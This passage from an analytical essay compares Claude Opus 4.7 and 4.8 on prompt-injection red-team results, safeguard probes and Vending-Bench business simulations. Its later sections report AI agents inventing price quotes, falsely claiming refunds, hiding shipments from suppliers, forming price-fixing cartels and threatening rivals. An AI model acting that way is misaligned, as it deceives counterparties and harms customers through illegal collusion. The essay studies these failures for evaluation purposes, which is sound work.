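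It is hard to say how much this bias matters. Half of the attempts on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded, even though the red-teamers didn't develop the attacks against it either, so the attacks can work on other models. But they don't work equally well on all of them. Anthropic reports in the Sonnet 5 system card that the same attacks succeeded on 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, although the two models did about equally well in coding. Opus 4.8's lower rate could therefore mean that it resists browser attacks in general better than Opus 4.7, or just that these particular attacks work less well on it.

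A second live bounty, which used 11 new scenarios in tool use, coding and computer use, had more reassuring results for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that 0.19% of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded, which tied with Sonnet 5 for the lowest rate, compared with 3.08% for GPT-5.5. In computer use, the rate against Opus 4.8 was 0.07%, about a hundredth of the automated attacker's rate. However, the scenarios were different, and the automated attacker optimised its attacks directly against the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Most real attackers have neither advantage. Anthropic doesn't mention Opus 4.7 in its discussion of this bounty, so we can't tell from it whether people also find the newer version easier to hijack.

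### Could the computer-use gap be chance?

With only 14 scenarios, a gap of seven to one could be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, estimates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least that large. Each version faced the same 14 scenarios, which gives 28 pairings of a version with a scenario, and the attacker succeeded in eight. If the two versions were equally easy to hijack, those eight successes would fall at random among the 28 pairings.

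There are 3,108,105 ways to choose eight pairings from 28. In 51,051 of them, at least seven of the eight belong to Opus 4.8:

[C(14,7) × C(14,1) + C(14,8) × C(14,0)] / C(28,8) = (48,048 + 3,003) / 3,108,105 ≈ 0.016

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. An equally large gap in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice this probability, about 0.033. The gap is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The same test on the coding results, 23 of 40 against 24 of 40, gives a p-value of 1, so they show no sign of a difference in how many scenarios an attacker can eventually break.

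Fisher's test treats the two sets of scenarios as separate samples, but both versions faced the same scenarios, so a paired test would be more suitable. It uses only the scenarios where the attack succeeded against one version but not the other, and checks whether they favour one version more than chance would predict.

A paired test requires the results for each scenario, which Anthropic did not publish, but the totals leave only two possibilities. If the one scenario that broke for Opus 4.7 also broke for Opus 4.8, then six scenarios broke only for Opus 4.8 and none only for Opus 4.7, and the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 0.031. If that scenario did not break for Opus 4.8, then seven broke only for Opus 4.8 and one only for Opus 4.7, and the p-value is about 0.070. The gap is therefore significant at the usual 0.05 threshold only if the same scenario broke for both models.

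Another reason for caution is that computer use stands out partly because it had the largest gap of the four surfaces. A simple correction for testing four surfaces lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which the computer-use result doesn't meet. But Opus 4.8 also did worse in computer use with reasoning off, and in both reasoning settings with safeguards on. These results aren't independent, since they come from the same 14 scenarios, but they make it less likely that the gap comes from a few lucky attempts.

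Opus 4.8 was most likely easier to hijack than Opus 4.7 in computer use, though the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The browser test has 129 environments, so chance is less likely to explain the difference there. At least one attack succeeded in 81 of them against Opus 4.8 and in 101 against Opus 4.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. But the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and a significance test can't correct for that.

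### Do safeguards close the gap?

Anthropic acknowledges in the system card's summary that Opus 4.8 is somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, but says that its safeguards close the gap "in practice". The main safeguards are probes, small detectors that check the model's internal activations for signs of an injection. The table below gives attack success rates, in percent, with safeguards on.

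| Test | Opus 4.7, reasoning on | Opus 4.8, reasoning on | Opus 4.7, reasoning off | Opus 4.8, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, per attempt | 0.43 | 2.09 | 1.76 | 4.11 |
| Coding, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 25.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Computer use, per attempt | 0.61 | 5.11 | 0.50 | 3.75 |
| Computer use, scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 14.3 | 57.1 | 35.7 | 64.3 |
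| Browser, per attempt | 4.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Browser, scenarios broken within 10 attempts | 12.4 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 |

The claim is true of the browser, where Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 with safeguards on. But Opus 4.8 also did better there with safeguards off, so there was no measured gap for the safeguards to close.

In coding, safeguards cut the per-attempt attack success rate by 70% for Opus 4.8 and by 82% for Opus 4.7. The gap between the two versions shrank from 4.7 to 1.7 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's rate went from three times that of Opus 4.7 to nearly five times. Anthropic calls this "a slight regression" in the coding section of the card. The difference in broken scenarios, 15 of 40 against 10 of 40, could easily be due to chance.

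In computer use, safeguards cut Opus 4.8's per-attempt attack success rate by only 28%, leaving it more than eight times as high as Opus 4.7's. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in eight of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and two against Opus 4.7.

Safeguards bring the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 down to about that of Opus 4.7 without safeguards in coding, but not in computer use. In coding, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with safeguards and 2.34% against Opus 4.7 without them. In computer use, the rates were 5.11% and 0.46%. This comparison is generous to Opus 4.8 and is the wrong one for most people deciding whether to upgrade, because someone who has safeguards with the new version probably had them with the old one.

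Independent reviewers criticised the summary on similar grounds. One argued that it gave too little weight to a fourfold rise in computer-use scenarios broken with safeguards on, and another considered the computer-use figures bad enough to rule the model out for that work. The first reviewer also pointed out that the attacker broke 21.4% of Mythos Preview's scenarios both with and without safeguards, and suggested that Mythos Preview's robustness came from the model itself. That is weak evidence because it amounts to only three of 14 scenarios, but Opus 4.8's results also suggest that these safeguards can't make up for a weaker model in computer use.

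According to VentureBeat, the low browser figures apply to Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, and customers who build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface don't get those safeguards. If the shop owner's purchasing agent is built that way, the results with safeguards off are the relevant ones, unless the owner adds separate defences.

Anthropic later strengthened its browser safeguards. By June 2026, they had reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts, according to the Sonnet 5 system card. The July system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the strongest configuration, auto mode, which combines probes that check what the agent reads with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. An attack has to get past both. This is strong protection for browser users, but the July card still gives a 5.11% success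 rate against Opus 4.8 in computer use with safeguards, with attacks succeeding in eight of 14 scenarios.

### Fewer false alarms

Anthropic's other defence is that Opus 4.8 raises fewer false alarms, which could make a somewhat higher attack success rate worth accepting.

The value of this trade depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents, of which ten contain an injection. If the false-alarm rate falls by one percentage point, the user avoids about 100 interruptions. If the attack success rate rises from 0.43% to 2.09%, as it did in coding with safeguards on, the user can expect an extra 0.17 hijackings. That is about 600 interruptions avoided for each extra hijacking, or about 220 with the computer-use figures.

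The one-point fall is only an illustration. Anthropic says false alarms fell but gives no false-alarm rates alongside its injection results, so readers can't tell whether the gain was large enough to justify the extra risk. Its argument is plausible, but a user can't check it without testing both versions on harmless documents.

Later models offer some evidence that such a trade-off exists but isn't fixed. Attacks succeeded on only 0.31% of coding attempts against Sonnet 5, but Anthropic lists oversensitivity to suspected injections among the complaints from staff who tried the model before its release. Opus 5 had a similarly low rate, 0.56%, and Anthropic doesn't list that complaint among the main themes of early feedback on the model. This feedback is informal, and Anthropic didn't collect it to compare the two models, but it suggests that a developer can make a model much harder to hijack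 than Opus 4.8 without making it noticeably over-suspicious.

### Did Opus 4.8 become less careful in general?

Opus 4.8 was also more willing than Opus 4.7 to carry out harmful tasks for its own user. In a test with 112 malicious computer-use tasks, such as unauthorised surveillance, it refused 81.70% of the time, down from 89.29% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes most of the drop to Opus 4.8 being more willing to start a task without considering whether its purpose might be harmful. For example, it was more likely to treat collecting public data as an ordinary technical job.

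This failure differs from prompt injection because the malicious request comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey within limits. It's debatable whether an agent should question every request to collect public data. But both failures could come from a habit of acting before checking where a request came from or what it is for.

Results from other Claude models give this idea some support. The three models that refused most often in this test were Mythos Preview and Opus 5, both at 93.75%, and Opus 4.7. Injections also hijacked these three least often in computer use, on 0.43% to 0.54% of attempts. The other four, Mythos 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, refused 81.70% to 85.71% of the time, and injections hijacked them on 0.82% to 12.0% of attempts. However, seven related models from one developer are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

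Other results suggest that Opus 4.8 isn't less careful in general. In Anthropic's test of malicious requests in Claude Code, its coding agent, Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of the requests and Opus 4.7 refused 91.15%. Opus 4.8 later refused 89.42% on an updated version of the test, but Anthropic published no new figure for Opus 4.7, so it's unclear whether Opus 4.8 would still score higher.

The two clearest signs of reduced care, fewer refusals and more successful injections, are both in computer use. This suggests that something changed in how Opus 4.8 handles computer-use tasks specifically. The link to the removed training is not obvious, because Anthropic describes that training as covering business skills and adversarial agents and doesn't say whether it involved operating a computer through screenshots and a mouse.

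## How to measure whether counterparts can cheat an agent

Cheating is harder to spot than prompt injection, because a payment to a dishonest wholesaler looks the same as a payment to an honest one. To count the failures, the tester has to know which sellers were dishonest and what price an honest seller would have accepted. This is hard to learn in real trade, so the main comparison of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 comes from a simulated business, where the tester decides which sellers cheat.

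### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves the delivered goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. An agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and the run ends early if an agent misses the fee for more than ten days in a row.

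A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to its instructions, the model's score is only its bank balance at the end of the year.

Some of the suppliers try to exploit the agent by quoting unreasonable prices, or by attracting it with a good offer and then substituting a worse one. Honest suppliers also try to get as much as they can, so the agent has to bargain with every supplier and work out for itself whom to trust. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand expensive refunds.

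In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade stock and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. An agent can therefore lose money to other agents as well as to suppliers. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a large markup.

Arena results are harder to use for comparing two versions, because an agent's balance depends on its rivals. Opus 4.8 lost to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in May 2026. In June it beat a newer model, Claude Fable 5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). An agent can also lose in the Arena without anyone deceiving it, for example because a rival sells the same drinks for less.

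### Better measures than the bank balance

The final balance is a reasonable measure of how well an agent runs a business, but a poor measure of how easily suppliers can cheat it. It is roughly

$500 + sales − cost of stock − fraud losses − refunds − fees.

Gullibility affects the fraud losses and part of the cost of stock, while the rest of the score depends on other skills. An agent that loses $3,000 to fraud but sells a lot might end the year with $8,000, while one that loses nothing to fraud but leaves its machine half empty might end with $1,500. The first agent scores higher even though it is easier to cheat.

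A low balance is weak evidence of any particular mistake, because even good models earn far less than they could. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a year. Opus 4.7, with one of the highest balances of any model, reached about 17% of that.

A more direct measure is the total money an agent sends to fraudulent sellers, which the tester can add up because the simulation records who they are. But an agent that writes to forty suppliers will meet more fraudulent ones than an agent that writes to four, and may lose more money even if it is better at spotting them. The share of fraudulent offers that the agent paid for corrects for this. The tester should also report the number of false alarms, meaning honest offers that the agent turned down.

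Overpaying needs its own measure, because an agent can overpay a genuine seller who delivers the goods. The tester can compare the price paid with the lowest price the seller would have accepted. If a wholesaler asks $2.00 a can but would settle for $1.00, a buyer who pays $1.20 got 80% of the available discount, and a buyer who pays $1.80 got 20%. A language model playing the seller may have no fixed minimum, in which case the tester has to estimate one, perhaps from the best price any buyer got. This measure reflects weak bargaining as well as gullibility. An agent can also score well by lying about rival offers, so a low price isn't always a sign of good judgement.

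The tester can also record whether the agent checked a seller's claims before it paid. An agent that hears about a membership with better prices could ask for the members' price list, get a quote from another wholesaler or place a small order first. This measure depends less on luck than the amount of money lost does, because an agent that pays without checking is careless even when the seller is honest.

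Only claims that the agent was able to check should count. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) uses a similar rule to count the lies that agents tell. Because models often misremember prices, a false statement counts as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text it could see at the time) or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The same rule could separate gullibility from forgetting, since an agent that pays a supplier again while the evidence of an earlier fraud is still in its context window has failed to act on evidence it still had.

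### How much worse Opus 4.8 did

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gives the final balances of both versions at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | $7,945 |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | $2,184 |

More reasoning helped Opus 4.7 and hurt Opus 4.8. The high setting is more relevant to most users because Anthropic made it the default for Opus 4.8.

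The card gives neither the number of runs nor error bars for these balances. Andon Labs normally averages five runs per model, and its public leaderboard now lists Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± $1,181. The figures after the ± for the ten leading models range from $373 to $2,094. Suppose that these are standard errors, which is the cautious reading, and that Opus 4.8 was as variable as the most variable of the ten. The standard error of the difference would then be

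√(1,181² + 2,094²) ≈ $2,400.

The gap at maximum effort is 3.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap at high effort, Opus 4.8's default setting, is slightly less than one standard error, which chance could easily produce. The balances are therefore only weak evidence that Opus 4.8 ran the business worse than Opus 4.7 at the default setting.

Andon Labs also examined the agents' dealings with suppliers, which bear more directly on cheating. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run it spent over $9,000 on the "membership". It was also worse at bargaining, accepting prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

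A ratio like this thirtyfold one can depend heavily on a single loss. Suppose Opus 4.8 lost $12,000 to fraud across all its runs and Opus 4.7 lost $400. Without the $9,000 membership, Opus 4.8 would have lost $3,000, and the ratio would fall from 30 to 7.5. That would still be a large difference, but it would come from frequent small mistakes, whereas the original ratio could come mostly from one large mistake, which the shop owner could guard against with a spending limit. Results for each run would show whether the losses came mostly from many small mistakes or one large one.

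The bargaining result is probably more robust, because an agent bargains over many orders in a year, so no single order can explain a twofold difference in the usual price. The purchase price also has a large effect on profits. If a can sells for $2.00, an agent that buys it for $0.60 makes $1.40, and one that pays $1.20 makes $0.80. Andon Labs found that the most successful models in the benchmark tend to be good at finding low prices, either by bargaining hard or by switching to better suppliers.

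### Was it gullible or forgetful?

Opus 4.8 also made mistakes that had little to do with suppliers. It often left its machine mostly empty, while Opus 4.7 kept its own stocked. In the Arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, Opus 4.8 priced a Coke well above its competitors and wouldn't lower the price even when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning" in its reasoning.

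Some of these mistakes may have begun with a bad purchase. An agent that has spent $9,000 on a worthless membership may not have enough left to buy stock, and one that pays twice as much for a Coke has to charge more to make the same profit. If the membership run was one of the five behind the $2,992 average, that payment alone lowered the average by at least $1,800, or nearly a quarter of the gap at maximum effort. The resulting lost sales could have cost more than the payment itself. But an agent that keeps its price high after sales have stopped has misjudged its customers, regardless of what it paid for the drinks.

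A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain what went wrong with the vending machine, since Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all its capability tests. One of these was AutomationBench, in which an agent uses business software to complete office tasks in a simulated company, while following the company's policies and ignoring planted distractions. Opus 4.8 passed 15.5% of the tasks, compared with 9.9% for Opus 4.7.

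Memory is a more serious alternative. A model's context window holds a limited amount of text. When a long run fills the window, the agent replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary leaves out details, which might include that one supplier has already cheated the agent or that another sells the same drinks for half the price.

At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to compact its context more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects this is why Opus 4.8 did much better at high effort, where it reasoned less and could remember things for longer. Judging by its notes, the agent also seemed to be losing track. It rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping files, including biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE.

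The second run gives a rough idea of how much the extra compaction cost. At high effort, Opus 4.8 used about as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 did at maximum effort, so these two settings are the best pair to compare. Opus 4.7 finished $5,150 ahead:

$10,937 − $5,787 = $5,150.

That is 65% of the original gap of $7,945, so extra forgetting seems to explain about a third of the loss at maximum effort.

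When both versions run at high effort, the gap is only $2,184, or 27% of the original. About half of that narrowing came from Opus 4.7, which earned $2,966 less when it reasoned less. That drop isn't evidence about Opus 4.8's memory, so this comparison makes forgetting look more important than the evidence supports. All these shares are rough because there were probably few runs.

How much money an agent loses by forgetting also depends on how it stores its memories. Anthropic ran Vending-Bench with the benchmark's own context management instead of Claude's built-in tool. A shop owner whose agent keeps a reliable list of bad suppliers outside the context window might lose less than the benchmark suggests.

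Forgetting caused by too much reasoning evidently doesn't explain every weak result in this business. Fable 5 also ended well below Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs found that changing its reasoning effort made little difference.

The published figures don't show whether Opus 4.8 was still easy to cheat at high effort, because Andon Labs doesn't break down scam losses and supplier prices by effort level. If scam losses fell close to those of Opus 4.7 once the agent could remember more, forgetting is the more likely cause. If they stayed many times higher, the agent was probably too trusting. The higher balance fits both explanations, since an agent with a better memory would also keep its machine better stocked.

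A much shorter test could separate the two causes. The tester could give each version one supplier's emails in an empty context window, with obvious signs of fraud, and record whether it pays. Forgetting can't explain a bad payment in an exchange that short. The test would also need honest offers, to catch a model that refuses everyone.

Such a test would also give more precise results for the money. Andon Labs reports that one simulated year with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $476, which may be why the company runs each model only five or six times. A few hundred short exchanges would probably cost less. Short exchanges wouldn't cover frauds that build up over months, such as when a supplier delivers reliably until a large order comes in, so a tester would still need some long runs.

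Opus 4.8 was probably easier to cheat than Opus 4.7. The bargaining results and the scam losses both support this, and Anthropic itself describes Opus 4.8 as more susceptible to scammers. How much easier it was to cheat is unclear. The drop from $10,937 to $2,992 overstates the difference, because the empty machine, the overpriced drinks and the forgetting also contributed to the drop.

### Other agents that lost money to people and rivals

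Several other trials have found agents that customers, suppliers or rival agents could exploit. None compares two versions of a model that differ in one known part of their training, so none tests a training change. They are still useful for judging which tricks work and what besides training can protect agents.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a joint trial with Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Customers manipulated the agent into selling goods at a substantial loss, a failure that a test with only dishonest suppliers would miss.

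For the project's second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which had special training as a shopkeeper. It also gave the agent customer records, better web search and an inventory that listed what each item had cost. An agent that can see what an item cost is less likely to sell it for less, even to a persuasive customer. Because the model and the tools changed together, any improvement between the phases could have come from either.

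The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its offices, with one agent running it and a second acting as chief executive. Even with the second agent in charge, journalists convinced the first within days to give its goods away as part of an economic experiment in doing without prices, AIport recounts. According to *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents started with $1,000, and purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish helped ruin them financially.

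These customers were adaptive attackers looking for ways to fool the machine. Their success is good evidence that determined people could exploit the agent, but it is little help in estimating how much an ordinary shop would lose, because most customers only want to buy a drink.

Models other than Claude also trust suppliers too much. Andon Labs, as quoted by Futurism, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 struggled in Vending-Bench 2 mostly because of "having too much trust in its environment and its suppliers". In one case, the model paid a supplier before it had received an order specification. The model failed to check before paying, which a tester could count whether or not the supplier was honest.

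Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) measured manipulation and prompt injection in the same simulated market, where customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. Some businesses used fake credentials or false claims of popularity, and others planted instructions in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these attacks. Businesses that planted instructions received all the payments from GPT-4o and two small open models, and the small models also paid more to businesses that used ordinary persuasion.

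The Microsoft researchers also found a weakness that a seller could exploit without lying. The agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as a better product. Such an agent would overpay even if every seller were honest, so a test that counts only payments to fraudsters would not detect the problem.

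## Whether resistance to cheats comes with cheating

The training that Anthropic removed before Opus 4.8 had made Opus 4.7 harder to cheat but also less honest. If resistance to cheats always comes with dishonesty, the shop owner has to choose between an agent that loses money to dishonest wholesalers and one that lies even to honest wholesalers. But Opus 4.7 may have had both traits only because of how Anthropic scored it in training.

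Andon Labs has described how about a dozen models behaved in Vending-Bench. Those results count against the idea that a model must be willing to cheat in order to resist being cheated, although they are much better evidence about profit and lying than about resistance to fraud.

### Four ways to a better balance

Suppose the shop owner's agent needs 1,000 cans of cola and a wholesaler asks $1.50 each. The agent could check that price against two other wholesalers' prices. It could bargain hard, offering $1.00 and walking away if the wholesaler refuses. It could deceive the wholesaler by inventing a rival's quote of $1.00. Or it could collude with the shop next door so that both shops charge customers 50 cents more.

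Checking protects the owner from cheats, and bargaining from honest sellers who ask too much. Neither requires lying, since a buyer can keep its highest price secret or turn down an offer without giving a reason. Deceiving and colluding make money at the expense of suppliers and customers. In the United States, the Sherman Act makes price-fixing a crime.

A reward for profit doesn't distinguish between these methods. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the training procedure changes the model after each run in proportion to

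(R − b) × (the sum, over all actions in the run, of the change that makes each action more likely),

where R is the run's final score and b is the average score of similar runs. The factor R − b is the same for every action. If a run ends $600 above average, the procedure reinforces the price check and the invented quote alike. Over many runs, the effect on useless actions tends to average out. An invented quote that lowers the price isn't useless, so the model learns to invent quotes unless something in the score penalises it.

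Training with dishonest suppliers may make an agent more likely to lie. A developer has to include some in the environment to teach the agent to check claims, but the agent has little to lose by lying to a supplier that was going to cheat it anyway. Simulated suppliers may also be easier to fool than real ones, who can ask to see a rival's quote. In one run that Andon Labs describes, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier for $1.00 without success. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. An honest request for $1.00 might also have worked, but a reward for profit would still have reinforced the lie.

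Agents can profit from colluding, and one of them can profit again by breaking the agreement. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If 90 customers a day split evenly among the agents' three machines, each machine makes 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day at the agreed price. A machine charging one cent less could win all 90 customers and make 90 × $0.64 = $57.60.

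This explains how one environment could teach all four behaviours, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's did. The direct evidence is Anthropic's statement that the removed training had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic doesn't say in that statement how it scored the model, so a reward for profit is only a guess, though an obvious one for training in business skills.

The behaviour of Opus 4.8 fits part of this explanation. After the training was removed, Andon Labs found no deception, but the model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. If that training had been the only source of both behaviours, the price-fixing should have stopped too. Models may also learn about cartels from the books and news in their early training, and a prompt that asks for maximum profit may be enough to make them use that knowledge.

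### Could the dishonesty spread to other work?

A model uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for all its work. Training that makes it more likely to invent a price quote may affect only how it haggles, or it may strengthen a broader tendency to say whatever completes the task. In the second case, the model might also tell its own user that a program had passed tests that the model never ran. If several training environments happen to reward false statements, training should favour the broader tendency because it is rewarded in all of them rather than in only one, though this is conjecture.

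Andon Labs suggests a different mechanism, in which models are drawn to bad behaviour that their training rewards but avoid thinking of themselves as bad, so they look for excuses. In Andon Labs' June 2026 test, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". A model that has learned to make such excuses could use them in many kinds of work. This is also conjecture, because Andon Labs observed the excuses but not the training that supposedly led to them.

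Some evidence suggests that the misconduct stays within limits. Fable 5 lied to a supplier and colluded with rivals, but it wouldn't commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Claude Opus 5 is a clearer case. Anthropic reported on 24 July 2026 that Opus 5 was its most aligned model yet on an automated behaviour audit. The Japanese site TechFeed dates an Arena round with Opus 5 to the same day. In its Arena games, the model invented quotes and broke agreements with its rivals.

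Both findings can be true. A model could be ruthless in business competitions and honest elsewhere, and its score on an audit that covers many situations might hardly change. This would reassure people who use the model to write code, but not the shop owner, whose agent does business all day.

Claude World, a fan site, claims that instructions and training limit such behaviour when people use Claude for coding. That may be right, but the site offers no measurements.

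### How successive models behaved

The table gives each model's average balance when it ran the business alone, its losses to scams, and its misconduct, some of which comes from Arena games. A dash means no result was reported.

| Model | Balance | Losses to scams | Deception | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | – | Invented quotes, lied about refunds | Formed cartels |
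| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | About a thirtieth of Opus 4.8's | Invented quotes, lied about refunds | Formed cartels |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | Lied about refunds | Formed cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | – | None found | Joined some cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 (maximum effort), $5,787 (high) | About 30 times Opus 4.7's | None found | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | – | Invented a quote | Started cartels |
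| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – | Invented quotes | Cartels in all six Arena games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | – | Tricked rivals over a price floor | Proposed the price floor |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | None found | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – | Invented quotes | None found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – | Lied to suppliers | None found |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – | Lied to suppliers and rivals | None found |
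| Claude Fable 5.2 | – (ranked 12th) | – | – | – |

The misconduct in Claude models began with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Andon Labs. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels and falsely claimed to have paid refunds. They also used rivals' dependence on them for stock to dictate the rivals' prices.

Opus 4.8 kept only the price-fixing. In one game it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

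Andon Labs called Fable 5 a partial step back. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, and in five Arena runs it was the only model to initiate price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

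Opus 5 set a profit record in July and behaved worse. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, but later proposed that it and its rivals set price floors and divide up products. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

The count of broken truces is hard to interpret because some of the truces were illegal price-fixing agreements. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) describes Opus 5 as pretending to agree on prices while secretly lowering its own. This deceives its rivals, but customers pay less when a cartel breaks down. An agent that kept all its price-fixing agreements would break no truces but do customers more harm.

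In September, Andon Labs tested three more models, and none colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. But all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers.

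Lying and colluding don't seem to be a single trait, because Opus 4.8 fixed prices without any detected lying and Opus 5.5 lied without fixing prices. A developer who removes one behavior can't assume that the other is also gone.

### Does an honest agent have to earn less?

Among the three Opus models, honesty came with lower profit. Opus 4.7 lied and earned a lot, Opus 4.8 stopped lying and earned much less, and Opus 5 went back to lying and earned slightly more than Opus 4.7. But misconduct is evidently not enough for a high profit. Fable 5 lied and colluded, yet its balance was well below that of Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort, and it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

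OpenAI's models are better evidence that cheating isn't necessary either. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April 2026 with clean tactics. Andon Labs titled its post on the result "Bad Behavior Is Not Necessary". The prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real, and it refunded every customer who asked, whereas Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests and paid none.

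Two findings qualify this result. GPT-5.5 joined some price cartels in the April tests, although it accepted no invitations in the five Arena runs in June. And when each model ran the business alone, Opus 4.7 earned about 45% more than GPT-5.5, the honest model. That gap may be chance, because it is slightly less than two standard errors if the ± figures on the leaderboard are standard errors.

GPT-6 Astra is the strongest counterexample. It never lied, according to Andon Labs, and its $15,515 is the highest balance in the table. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and earned about $1,100 less. However, Astra costs $810 per run and GPT-6 Sol $104, so Astra may be a more capable model that can do well without lying. We can't tell from this comparison what Astra would have earned if it had lied.

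An agent that may lie can do everything an honest agent can, so its highest possible profit in this simulation is at least as high. But this matters only to an agent that has run out of honest ways to improve. GPT-6 Astra was far from that point, since it made only about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn.

The cost of honesty also depends on the kind of dishonesty. Across six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic. That is about $109 per run for GPT-5.6 Sol. It won the competition with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000, as TechFeed reports. If those balances are averages over the same runs, paying refunds cost the winner about 1.5% of its final balance. (The $11,182 that some news reports attach to this competition is Opus 5's score when it ran the business alone.)

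Lying to suppliers could be worth far more. Opus 5.5 used a false claim to get a price of $1.00, 26% below the $1.35 it had been paying, and an agent that buys drinks all year could repeat that saving. Lying also complicates the comparison of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Opus 4.7 got prices about half as high as Opus 4.8's, but it invented quotes and Opus 4.8 apparently didn't, so some of its advantage in bargaining may have come from lying.

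Avoiding scams is different, because an agent can turn down a bad offer, such as a worthless membership, without lying to anyone. If a model that avoids scams also lies, the same training probably taught it both. A developer could in principle separate the two by rewarding the refusal and penalising the lie.

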